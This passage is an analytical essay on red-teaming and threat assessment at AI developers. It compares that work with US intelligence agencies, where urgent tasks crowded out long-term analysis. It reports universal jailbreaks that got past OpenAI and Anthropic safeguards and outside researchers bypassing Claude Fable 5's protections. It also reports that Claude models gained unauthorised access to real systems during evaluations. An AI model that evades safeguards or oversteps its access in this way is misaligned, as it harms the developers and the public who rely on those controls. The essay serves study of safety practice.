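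Four private red-teaming organisations began testing on 3 June 2026, five weeks before OpenAI published the card. They could read the monitor's reasoning and see its verdicts in real time, which real attackers cannot do. The Frontier Model Forum says many developers give testers this kind of advantage so that the results err on the side of caution. OpenAI says it mitigated, before launch, all the problems these four organisations found.

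The AI Security Institute had similar access and found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. The jailbreaks did not appear to reduce the model's skill. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate each one the institute had reported by launch, but the institute expects more testing to find similar ones. The feedback was fast and clear, and it showed that expert attackers with inside information could still bypass the safeguards. It did not show whether a long series of such repairs makes misuse less likely.

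Developers can also speed up the diagnosis. When the institute tested OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards, the company switched off selected protections so that testers could examine parts of the system separately.

A cycle can also end too early, before anyone has attacked the repaired safeguards, and the developer can then only predict whether the repair works. The institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, and the technology news site The Decoder reports that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

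### Findings that altered a release

Developers have often changed a product's safeguards before release because of red-team findings. Ahmad and colleagues describe testers who found a class of prompts that got past the block on sexually explicit images in OpenAI's DALL-E image generators. OpenAI reinforced the block before deploying the system.

OpenAI's account of red-teaming GPT-5.6 describes stronger safeguards but does not mention a delayed launch. The company took a more conservative approach while it continued to strengthen the system against attackers who adapt. The cyber safeguards on Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. They also interrupt some legitimate work, so OpenAI lets users retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

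OpenAI did delay parts of Astra's development and release, but for the reasons given earlier, not because of an exploit. Red-teamers then helped check the new protections. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and attacked Astra with its latest automated red-teaming systems.

The finding with the largest effect came from outside the developer, after launch. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with what it called its strongest safeguards to date. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed them and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government learned of the findings and on 12 June barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5.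 Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The order applied even to foreign nationals working for Anthropic in the United States, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, and Anthropic disagreed with the order. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

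This case only partly supports the argument that a demonstrated failure is hard to dispute. Anthropic accepted that the bypass worked and repaired it within weeks, but disputed its significance. In Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had a strong interest in these findings. It also reports that government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

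### What a clean result means

A red team may find no exploit even when one exists. Suppose a red team makes 300 independent attempts to break Tern's safeguards, each with a 1% chance of success. All 300 would fail about one time in twenty. An attacker making 300 attempts at the same odds would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can do better, because they learn from failed attempts and share what works.

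Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) survey the practice in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They think it can be valuable alongside other methods, but warn that presenting it as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater". OpenAI added a similar caution about its alignment tests to the Astra card six days after the launch, noting that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

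Many supporters of red-teaming can accept all of this because they are not trying to prove that a system is safe. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. They therefore borrow from computer security the goal of making an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. OpenAI's tests of Astra with multi-turn attacks fit this goal. Attackers get a growing number of attempts, and the model succeeds only if it withstands every one. This gives an estimate of how much effort an attacker needs, which is more useful than a statement that testers found nothing.

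This answer succeeds, but it limits what a developer can conclude. One serious exploit shows that a safeguard fails and can justify holding back a release. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence for releasing a model, and its strength depends on how hard and how skilfully the testers tried.

### Easy findings and grave ones

A harder objection is that exploits can get too much attention because they are easy to act on. A recorded failure has an owner and often a deadline, while a slow-moving risk such as weight theft may have neither. If Anthropic's account of Fable 5 is right, a bypass that exposed no capabilities beyond those of weaker models made a leading product unavailable to all its users for more than two weeks. It also occupied the company's staff and led to a classifier that makes ordinary coding a little harder.

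Supporters reply that developers should rank their findings. Anthropic is drafting a shared scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn it into an attack
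- how easily other people could find or obtain it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion. A universal jailbreak that anyone could copy from a website and get to work on the first try would score high on at least the last three.

OpenAI already sorts cyber jailbreaks in a similar way. Serious attacks take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model, and the effort rises steeply for an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each one. The company therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks, and tests promising ones on longer tasks to see whether they could sustain an attack.

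Ranking jailbreaks keeps a developer from putting a striking but minor one ahead of a worse one. But scoring how much a jailbreak adds over existing tools requires testing what this model and its rivals can do. The scale also leaves out harms that don't involve a jailbreak, so a developer could follow its ranking exactly and still spend nothing on securing its model weights.

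## How urgent work displaced long-term work in intelligence agencies

Many people who would prioritize broad assessment believe short-cycle work crowds out long-term work wherever the same staff do both. If they are right, a developer that lets its teams divide their own time will end up with little broad assessment, whatever its executives intended. American intelligence agencies have argued over the same problem since the 1940s.

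### Strategic, tactical and current intelligence

The US Defense Department defines tactical intelligence as what commanders need to plan and conduct tactical operations, and strategic intelligence as what governments and senior commanders need to form strategy, policy and large military plans. Heidenrich (2007) quotes both definitions in *The State of Strategic Intelligence* and complains that few people in the American agencies can explain what strategic intelligence is. When he asked, many guessed that it meant a long-range forecast, and some admitted they didn't know.

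Heidenrich traces the confusion of "strategic" with "long-range" to the Cold War. America's strategy was containment, holding back the Soviet bloc until its own troubles forced it to reform or collapse. That required patience, so the analysts supporting it wrote many forecasts covering several years. The armed forces also called nuclear weapons for use against Soviet cities "strategic" and those for the battlefield "tactical", and people came to link the words with distance. But some strategies have to work quickly, and the intelligence for them must arrive quickly too, as when a government has only days to decide whether to enter a war.

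Current intelligence is daily reporting and commentary on events, prepared for officials. Even when it covers an event as large as a coup in an allied country, it may not help anyone choose a strategy. People who write about the displacement often treat "long-term" and "strategic" as the same thing, but most of their evidence is about in-depth research. Strategic intelligence usually draws on such research, which can also serve other purposes.

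### German oil as a target

During the Second World War, the Research and Analysis branch of the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), a US intelligence agency, employed many scholars. In 1942 the Yale historian Sherman Kent supervised its studies of North African ports and railways for the coming Allied invasion. His team found most of the facts in books, trade journals, almanacs and company files. According to Jack Davis's *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, the team worked around the clock for several days. The studies impressed the military, but they served a particular operation and were not enough on their own to plan how to win the war.

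The branch's work on German industry went further. American air officers in London were planning a precision bombing campaign and needed to know which targets mattered most. They concluded that British sources had the raw information they needed, but that nobody in the air force could do the intensive searching required. *Beginnings of Air Targeting* recounts that they turned to civilians. The branch sent economists to London, where they became the Enemy Objectives Unit. The unit formally belonged to the American embassy's Economic Warfare Division, according to *Waging Economic Warfare From London* (Rostow, 1992).

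The economists identified oil production as the choke point of the German war effort. Guided by their analyses, Allied bombers first attacked fighter aircraft factories in 1943 and early 1944. Once Germany had fewer fighters, the bombers could attack its oil production. The shortage of aviation fuel almost entirely grounded the German air force, and by the end of 1944 the loss of diesel and petrol had immobilised thousands of tanks and trucks.

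This account comes from a history of the OSS that the CIA published and Heidenrich quotes. According to the same history, other people had already thought of attacking oil, and the economists helped persuade commanders to try it by documenting the case well. Their customers had also asked for the help and had bombers to send. The example shows how valuable deep research can be when it bears directly on a decision, but not that officials will use a study nobody requested.

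### Kent's book and Kendall's review

After the war the 1,500 researchers moved to the State Department, which divided them among its regional policy bureaus. Kent resigned over this in 1946. He set out his own model in *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949), which Davis considers probably the most influential book on American intelligence analysis.

Kent wanted analysts to give officials reliable knowledge of foreign countries. Analysts should point out facts that officials were neglecting and, if asked, analyse the alternatives, without saying which they preferred. He also wanted them to work in a separate organisation, because he feared that operational bosses would use them as extra operators, let research standards slip, and keep them too busy with trivial questions to do serious research. So Kent's book already argued that short-term demands could displace long-term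 research. His main reason for separation, though, was the risk that analysts would bend their conclusions to suit their bosses. He thought that problem had no solution, whereas good administration could at least partly prevent the others.

Kent recognised that analysts could not help officials without knowing what they were trying to do, and he conceded that being too far from policy was a greater danger than being too close. His compromise was to keep analysts and officials in separate organisations and use every available means to make each group familiar with the other.

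Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had briefly run Latin American analysis at the new CIA, reviewed Kent's book in *World Politics* in July 1949. He thought Kent had given analysts the wrong job. He objected to the preoccupation with prediction, which he said treated events as "a tape all printed up inside a machine", and wanted analysts to identify what the United States could change. For example, a leader can do little with a forecast that General de Gaulle will take power in France in six months, but can act on an analysis of the factors that will decide whether he does and how outsiders could influence them.

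Kendall also objected to Kent keeping analysts out of domestic politics, because analysts who could not discuss American policy could not compare it with the alternatives. He thought Kent's analysts would spend their time processing documents for mid-level planners instead of informing the top, politically responsible leaders. Kendall would have recruited more people trained in social theory and supplied them by telephone with information on developing situations.

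Kendall wanted analysts to be closer to leaders and events, but he did not advocate short-term work. He wanted working conditions that encouraged thought, and he wanted analysts to address America's place in the world as a whole. Davis doubts that Kendall and Kent ever had a real debate. Kent thanked Kendall for reading the manuscript but apparently did not think the review worth answering. Their disagreement is still relevant to how urgent work displaces long-term work. Analysts who work closely with officials gain readers, but those readers then ask for more of their time. Analysts can protect that time by keeping their distance, but they lose readers if they do.

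Brown (2020), in *What If Sherman Kent Was Wrong?*, argues that analysts' distance from policymakers has done more harm. In September 1962 Kent's office judged it highly unlikely that the Soviet Union would place offensive missiles in Cuba. Brown, a former intelligence officer, says the office's analysts were so far removed from their own government's policymaking that they did not appreciate how provocative the Soviet leader found American missiles in Turkey. That is a plausible cause of the error, but one bad estimate can't show that analysts closer to policymaking would have done better.

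In practice, the distance between analysts and officials changed with each president. During the 1950s Eisenhower discussed security policy at regular meetings, and the briefing books included formal intelligence estimates. Kennedy worked more informally, and analysts often delivered their papers too late. The CIA's move to suburban Virginia increased the distance, and Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger often bypassed the agency's judgements. Davis, who worked there at the time, recalls that its analysts became introverted and self-satisfied during the 1960s and 1970s. Many assumed that people would read their work if it was good.

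Robert Gates tried to change this as the CIA's head of analysis from 1982 to 1986. He wanted analysts to state in every assessment what it implied for American policy and, if possible, to point out a threat or opportunity its readers faced. Experienced analysts in Davis's classes objected, citing Kent. But by the early 1990s, analysts were writing far more memoranda at officials' request.

### Staffing after the Cold War

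The history of how agencies then divided their staff comes largely from *Strategic Warning* (Davis, 2003). Davis compares work on strategic warning (notice that the level or kind of danger has changed) with work on tactical warning (notice of a specific attack or other incident). He writes that the two were in rough balance at the CIA at least through the 1980s. This holds only if tactical warning includes all event reporting and crisis support, and strategic warning includes all research and forecasting.

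In the 1990s the agencies cut their analytic staff. Davis says the cuts seemed to fall much more heavily on strategic warning and other in-depth analysis than on tactical warning and day-to-day policy support. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, intelligence leaders moved another sizeable share of analysts to tactical warning, a decision Davis calls understandable.

He gives no staff numbers for any of these periods, and he was arguing for more people to work on strategic warning. But he had worked for the CIA as an employee or contractor since 1956, and he noted the weak points in his own account.

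Heidenrich goes further, claiming that the production and use of strategic intelligence had fallen to "egregiously low levels" since the Cold War. He quotes complaints from *Analytic Culture in the US Intelligence Community* (Johnston, 2005), a study of hundreds of analysts. One analyst recalled that some 15 years earlier they could spend about 60 per cent of their time on long-term products, compared with 20 to 25 per cent at the time of the study.

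This is one person's recollection, not an average, and that person's duties may also have changed over 15 more years of service. Other analysts in the study described the same trend, and one said that the agencies had got rid of their real analytic products and now just reported events. But Heidenrich chose these quotations to support his argument, so they cannot show how common the experience was. He notes that some supervisors believed the agencies did more strategic work than people generally reported.

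*Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (Davis, 2002) summarises two of several official inquiries that found similar pressures. In 1998 Admiral David Jeremiah examined why the agencies had failed to anticipate India's nuclear tests and recognised that the post-Cold War cuts had limited their capacity for strategic warning. The next year the CIA's Inspector General found that pressure for speed, brevity and decisive judgements kept analysts from using slower methods that test their assumptions.

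In 2005 a presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction reported that analysts and managers across the agencies repeatedly complained that they could not find time for long-term research. According to Heidenrich, the 9/11 Commission noted the same weakness.

As Davis and Heidenrich report them, these findings describe pressures and complaints but include no figures for staff hours or posts. Investigators who study a failure may also tend to conclude that agencies did too little of whatever might have prevented it. But the inquiries into different failures over seven years found much the same problem, so older analysts were probably not just being nostalgic.

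While some inquiries wanted analysts to have more distance from daily demands, a 1996 commission on the roles of the intelligence agencies recommended bringing them closer to officials. It was more worried that officials ignored analysis because they had too little contact with the people who wrote it. Heidenrich thinks the move towards officials went too far, and dates its start to Gates's time as CIA director, from 1991 to 1993. But Gates had been pushing analysts towards officials since 1982, and Davis estimates that the balance between urgent and long-term work held through the rest of that decade. Closeness alone therefore probably didn't displace long-term work. The agencies also lost staff in the 1990s and then faced a sudden demand for work on terrorism.

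### What officials used

One counterargument is that agencies exist to serve officials, who asked for current and tactical intelligence because they used it. Heidenrich himself accepts that close support for military operations led to the capture of Saddam Hussein and helped track down terrorists.

Long studies often had less effect. Brown cites a contemporary of Kent's who observed in 1962 that officials made most policy decisions without intelligence input, and says Kent grudgingly acknowledged this. Davis describes an analyst who moved to a policy job and concluded that officials delayed decisions for many reasons, but never to wait for intelligence. The research organisation RAND later held a conference on long-term and strategic analysis. According to a summary of the conference in Small Wars Journal, policymakers often found such analysis entertaining but regarded it as a luxury they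 had no time for.

If officials were ignoring most long studies, managers who had to cut staff in the 1990s could reasonably have started with the people who wrote them. In that case, the agencies would have given up some long-term work because it had little value to anyone.

Heidenrich replies that officials are poor judges of what they will need later. Many are occupied with the day's work, and their "long term" may be a few weeks or months, so they trust the agencies to look further ahead. He also argues that analysts become experts by writing long studies, even when only their colleagues read them. Davis similarly points to specialists who had time to learn about the Soviet Union's ethnic groups before the subject suddenly became important. If both are right, readership is a poor measure of long-term work, because much of the benefit comes years later, when the same analysts have to answer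 urgent questions. Neither Heidenrich nor Davis measures this benefit, but the delay would explain how an agency could cut long-term research for years before anyone noticed the loss.

Parts of the armed forces did want deep research when it helped them do their work. The Army's Special Forces had long used detailed studies of foreign societies to fight insurgencies, and the military paid private companies for studies of particular countries' politics, economies and cultures. Heidenrich suggests that people sometimes labelled such work "tactical" to get it more attention. These examples weaken his claim of a collapse, since some strategic work had evidently moved to contractors or changed its name. They also suggest that length was not the main obstacle. Heidenrich says that consumers have little use for papers that offer only "context" and do not help them carry out a strategy. Kendall made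 a similar complaint in 1949.

### Falling demand in the United States and Israel

Nearly two decades after Heidenrich's article, The Cipher Brief's *A Declining Demand for Strategic Intelligence?* (2026) argued that American and Israeli leaders may want less strategic intelligence than they used to. The opinion piece attributes this partly to the two governments relying less on deterring adversaries and more on destroying their capabilities. Its main examples are the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 and the American capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026. Deterring a government requires understanding what it wants, whereas bombing its weapons sites mainly requires knowing where they are.

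Leaders in both countries also increasingly decide for themselves whether a threat is imminent, and have lost confidence in their agencies' judgement. In Israel, the agencies' failure to understand what Hamas intended before its attack in October 2023 probably contributed to this. Agencies could end up producing less strategic intelligence because leaders want less of it, which would reduce leaders' demand further.

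The argument rests on a few recent decisions and public remarks, and it mostly concerns one part of strategic intelligence, the study of adversaries' intentions. The article concedes that it is unclear what leaders were told before the 2026 campaign about possible events in the Strait of Hormuz. Lower demand for strategic intelligence would not mean that leaders needed it less. In Stanford CDDRL's *Yossi Melman on Israeli Intelligence* (2026), Melman calls the killing of Iran's supreme leader on the first day of the campaign a tactical success, but he thinks Israel keeps failing to turn such precision into a lasting strategic result.

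Itai Shapira describes part of this trend in *The Main Challenges Facing Strategic Intelligence* (2020), published by the Israeli research institute INSS. He writes of an "addiction" to operational and tactical intelligence. New technology gives leaders more direct access to raw information, and the more of it they see, the more they feel they need. Judgements about another government's strategy are vaguer and harder to prove, so leaders may prefer their own judgement. Shapira presents this as a hypothesis that still needs testing, partly by interviewing leaders. He also reports that in 2019 the CIA's director said the agency had neglected its traditional capabilities against other states while concentrating on terrorism and military operations.

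### Why urgent work wins

There is direct evidence that deadlines displace long-term work. The Inspector General named pressure for speed as an obstacle to careful analysis, and an analyst in Johnston's study compared the job to cramming for final exams every day. Heidenrich notes that many useful public sources are not on the internet, and that analysts with a daily deadline rarely have time to look for them. Kent's wartime team had found most of its material in such sources.

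Urgent work also displaces long-term work because officials complain at once if they don't get the morning briefing, but nobody notices when an analyst hasn't written a study. The cuts of the 1990s fit this explanation, since managers can more easily cut work that nobody is waiting for. But the evidence is mostly indirect, because Davis does not describe how managers chose what to cut.

There is stronger evidence that career rewards favored short-term work. The 2005 commission found that agencies often rewarded analysts for the number of pieces they produced rather than their depth or quality. An analyst who could write ten short items in the time one long study took therefore had good reason to write the short ones.

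A shortage of experienced analysts can then keep long-term work from recovering. By 2006 about half of the analysts across the agencies had less than five years' experience. At the CIA, analysts with less than four years' experience outnumbered those with more than ten years' by ten to one. Gregory Treverton warned in a foreword to Johnston's book that many new analysts would lack mentors as older ones retired. Carl Ford, a former head of intelligence at the State Department, said the agencies had gone so long without doing strategic intelligence that most analysts no longer knew how. Only testimony like Ford's links the shortage of experience to the loss of strategic work, since the staffing figures don't show what caused that loss.

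Agencies can protect long-term work by giving it to a separate staff, but that has drawbacks. Davis wanted ordinary analytic units to do most strategic warning because they have the data, the specialists and the contacts with officials. He admitted that current work might displace in-depth research in those units, and also wanted some specialised staff whom analysts could join temporarily, away from the pressures of their home units. Heidenrich doubted that leaders could solve the problem by ordering more strategic reports, because analysts would still decide for themselves which work would advance their careers.

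A separate staff can also lose time to urgent work. The National Intelligence Council, a small senior body, oversaw a unit of analysts officially devoted to strategic intelligence. Robert Hutchings, a former chairman, worried that the council's own staff had become too involved in current intelligence because they were helping to prepare the president's morning briefing.

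## How developers divide staff, time and access now

No major AI developer is known to publish a budget or headcount that separates broad threat assessment from short-cycle red-teaming, and even the total number of people working on safety is disputed. Davis and Heidenrich likewise argued about the balance of intelligence work without staff figures.

The largest developers declined to give staff figures, so Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, used an estimate from Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, which together had more than 11,000 employees. In the column, which also ran in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Olson acknowledges that the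 count probably misses some staff. The count also includes temporary fellows and people who report flaws for a bounty. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimates were too low but gave no figures of their own. Glass.ai's definition of safety included protecting users' mental health, so even an exact total would not show how much of the work is threat assessment or red-teaming.

Job advertisements fill part of the gap, but they show what a company plans to do rather than what it has done. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) point out in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet. One advertisement can lead to ten hires or none. By their count in early March 2026, sales and related roles made up 31% of Anthropic's openings and 28% of OpenAI's, while research roles made up 12% and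 7%. They give no share for threat assessment or red-teaming.

### OpenAI's analysts and investigators

OpenAI keeps its long-range analysts apart from the staff who pursue particular attackers. The analysts work in the Strategic Intelligence and Analysis team, part of the Intelligence and Investigations department. According to OpenAI's job advertisement *Quantitative Intelligence Analyst*, the team monitors and forecasts abuse, geopolitical risks and strategic threats. The new analyst would look for weak early signs of risks that nobody has yet defined, model how the harm could develop, and design scenarios and stress tests to find gaps in the company's coverage. This work would help OpenAI set priorities and plan for contingencies.

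The same team also does quick work. The duties in OpenAI's *Technical Intelligence Analyst* job listing include producing "scaled, rapid risk analysis" and building dashboards and reusable tools for recurring tasks. Such tools could free the team's time for longer studies, though the rapid analysis could use up that time instead.

In a third advertisement, *Strategic Narrative and Impact Lead, Intelligence and Investigations*, OpenAI seeks someone to turn the department's analysis into briefings for executives and material for governments and the public. The post pays $288,000 to $425,000, compared with $198,000 to $320,000 for the quantitative analyst. OpenAI is evidently willing to pay to get its analysis read, whereas many CIA analysts once assumed that people would read good work without being prompted.

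OpenAI's Threat Intelligence team is part of its security department. *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering* describes investigators who follow sophisticated attackers from the first ambiguous signs to a finding, then pass it to the teams that detect misuse and ban accounts. This work is mostly tactical, but the team also advises executives on security strategy.

OpenAI's Preparedness team works on catastrophic risks. Digital Watch's *AI safety push sees Anthropic and OpenAI recruit explosives specialists* reports that the team was hiring researchers and a threat modeller to identify and forecast them. In July 2026 OpenAI was also advertising for a researcher in biological and chemical risks at $295,000 to $445,000 a year, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026).

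None of the three intelligence advertisements gives a turnaround time. OpenAI reached its first finding on Astra after only a few days of evaluations, not counting the earlier work on its framework.

### Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and its neighbours

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team had about 15 researchers in September 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models*). An earlier Wall Street Journal report, summarised by Ben's Bites, put the number at 11. Logan Graham, who leads the team, told Goldman that it protects society from Anthropic's own models, whereas security red teams usually protect an organisation from outside attackers. Its members study what a malicious user could do with a model and what models will be able to do a year later, and most of this work is broad threat assessment.

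The team runs thousands of evaluations, and the results can determine which safeguards a model needs. Its assessments led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, stricter protections for models that could significantly help someone obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic called the step precautionary and provisional.

Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) drew on a year of testing across four model releases. In that time, Claude went from solving less than a quarter of a set of capture-the-flag puzzles for high-school competitions to solving nearly all of them. Anthropic presented the work as "strategic warning" and argued that it lets the company move faster, because evaluation plans and thresholds are ready before a model arrives. It also said it wanted to run automated tests more often.

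The same specialists sometimes have to do broad assessment urgently to meet a release date. In February 2025, a controlled trial of uplift, a form of broad assessment, suggested that a forthcoming version of Claude could help terrorists make biological weapons. Hvylya's *A bioweapons scare in a hotel room*, which retells an investigation by TIME, describes how five members of the team left a conference and spent hours going over the results in a hotel room. They still could not tell whether the model was safe, and Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet by ten days. The company's post the following month reported that novices gained some uplift, but that even the best plan written with a model's help contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

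The team now spends part of its effort on defence. Recent posts on the team's Anthropic page describe a service that scans open-source software for vulnerabilities, and a project that used Claude to prove security properties in more than 100 software libraries.

In September 2025 the Frontier Red Team was part of Anthropic's policy division, while other safety and security teams reported to the company's technical leaders. Jack Clark, the co-founder who ran the division, told Goldman that the placement was deliberate because the team's evidence is meant to guide public debate as well as company decisions. Jen Weedon, who researches red-teaming at Columbia University, said that a red team's place in the organisation shapes its incentives. A team in the policy division has readers in government and a mandate to publish, but it also has some reason to choose work that makes Anthropic look responsible.

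The safeguards staff work closer to the product. Anthropic says its Safeguards organisation is responsible for deployment infrastructure, safety mechanisms and user policies. A research team attached to Safeguards plans to use what it learns there to inform threat models, and expects rapid feedback on whether its safety methods work. Anthropic's threat-intelligence staff investigate actual misuse, including the spying and weapons cases described earlier.

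Google DeepMind has disclosed less about how it organises this work. Goldman reports only that DeepMind runs its own safety evaluations and that its red teams, like OpenAI's, sit closer to technical security and research than Anthropic's does. A spokeswoman told Olson that an "extensive team" contributes to safety across the company.

### Days instead of weeks

Outside organisations do some of the testing and depend on developers for access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published shortly after the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, reports that some testers had far less time with models before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers, so they soon reach the developer's limit on requests.

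These limits hinder some kinds of testing more than others. Suppose five organisations share a connection to Tern that accepts 10,000 requests a day, so each can send 2,000. If one simulated attack on a hospital network takes 4,000 requests, a team with four days of access can run the simulation twice. Even if Tern succeeds in 30% of runs, both will fail about half the time, and the team may wrongly conclude that Tern cannot carry out the attack. A team looking for a jailbreak could use the same 8,000 requests for hundreds of short conversations, and a single success would be worth reporting.

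Short access suits searching for exploits better than measuring capabilities. The AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks within hours, whereas a bottleneck assessment can take a couple of weeks. Analysts can prepare for a short window by deciding beforehand what to test, as Anthropic says it does, but they can't run a trial with forty beginners in a few days.

Axios does not name the testers who lost time or the developers involved, and it gives no average. Other testers had longer. Four private organisations began work on GPT-5.6 five weeks before OpenAI published its safety report. But testers may also have reason to keep quiet about poor access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that developers grant access voluntarily, that "you have to stay on their good side", and that the short windows and limited access result from this.

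Cost is another constraint. Frontier models now score so highly on routine cyber benchmarks that testers need harder ones, which use more computing power. EquiStamp, which develops evaluations, received a request for a benchmark built from serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company dismissed the problem and told him its model could find new flaws itself on the open internet.

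Some evaluators want to start testing much earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal testing, so public release is no longer the important barrier. Earlier access would also give capability testers more time, though they would be studying an unfinished model.

### What the published frameworks promise

Frontier safety frameworks also suggest what developers prioritize. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers mostly at the non-profit SaferAI, graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the practice, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for limited information, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 75%, 90% or 100% for fuller treatment. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement that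 the company "may consider" something. The graders weighted the criteria by importance and combined them into four equally weighted dimensions.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave every developer a low overall score. Anthropic's was the highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. Risk identification, which includes risk modelling, had the lowest median of the four dimensions at 16%, but the others were only slightly higher, at 17%, 20% and 21%. Scores on individual criteria varied more.

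| What the graders looked for | Range of scores |
|---|---|
| Risk modelling | 4% to 41% |
| A process for finding unknown risks, such as open-ended red-teaming | 0% to 10% |
| Tracking changes outside the company, such as attackers' abilities | 0% to 50%, with ten of twelve at 10% or below |
| Rigour of capability evaluations | 0% to 64% |
| Safeguards against misuse | 10% to 40% |
| Measurable targets for those safeguards | None above 10% |
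| Security against theft of the model | 0% to 74% |

Meta scored highest on risk modelling because its framework describes threat scenarios for each catastrophe Meta wants to prevent. For example, it describes an automated attack on a large company's well-protected network and the abilities a model would need to carry it out. The graders also praised xAI for listing five concrete steps someone might take to design a biological or chemical weapon with AI.

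No company scored above 40% on safeguards against misuse, and none set a serious measurable target for them, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. These scores don't fit well with the idea that developers have worked on exploits at the expense of threat models, which might have produced strong commitments on safeguards and weak ones on risk modelling. The two kinds of work also seem poorly connected in companies' written commitments, since no company commits to using red-team findings to revise its risk models.

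A low score on risk modelling doesn't show that a company does none. The graders read only the frameworks, not system cards or research papers. Work like the attacker profiles that OpenAI drew up for GPT-5.3-Codex, which appeared in a system card, therefore wouldn't raise the score. Companies may also have good reasons not to publish a detailed account of how to cause a catastrophe. SaferAI's researchers accept that strong internal work may go unpublished, but believe that companies should document it.

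A high score doesn't prove good work either, because the study measures whether a commitment exists, not the quality of the process behind it, and companies may not keep their commitments. xAI had committed to share its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's grades apply to its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

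### What moved people in 2026

The largest known transfer of staff went into security. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide programme that began in early April. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers stopped training new models to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

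Anthropic's secondment programme started because its security team expected trouble: the company was using many more autonomous agents, and a model as capable as Mythos would attract well-resourced attackers. More people were moved because of this forecast than are known to have been moved because of any exploit. Some press coverage makes the programme look like a reaction to Anthropic's test incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* wrote at the start of September that the company "is seconding" the engineers, but by Anthropic's account the programme was already months old.

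Anthropic let the programme override research where necessary, but does not say which research and mentions no transfer of threat analysts. It also admits that the programme's forecast missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, where the July incidents took place.

Anthropic's response to the incidents interrupted broad assessment. It paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own. Those evaluations test capabilities, so the company temporarily stopped collecting some of the evidence it needs for its threat assessments. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to set up real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated systems in which models run. By 31 August the cyber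 evaluations had resumed, but some training environments remained on hold.

Outside testers now have more to do before they can begin. Anthropic asks those who use models with reduced cyber safeguards to cut off internet access by default, state the limits of each exercise in the prompt, and monitor the model continuously. It also asks them to confirm that each task is solvable and to have the model try to escape the sandbox under close supervision, ideally at length. These precautions are sensible, but if testers get only days with a model, the escape test may use up time they need for the evaluation.

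After July, OpenAI also worked mainly on containment, through the training pause, stricter isolation and wider monitoring described earlier. ITPro notes that OpenAI published plans for better security and that METR had completed an independent review of the incident. OpenAI has said how much computing power its monitoring uses, but is not known to have said how many staff it reassigned.

### What the law requires

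Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks to evaluate those models, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate the risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that a company can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for risk management. The Code's safety and security chapter also includes risk modelling among its measures, so signatories cannot rely on red-teaming alone.

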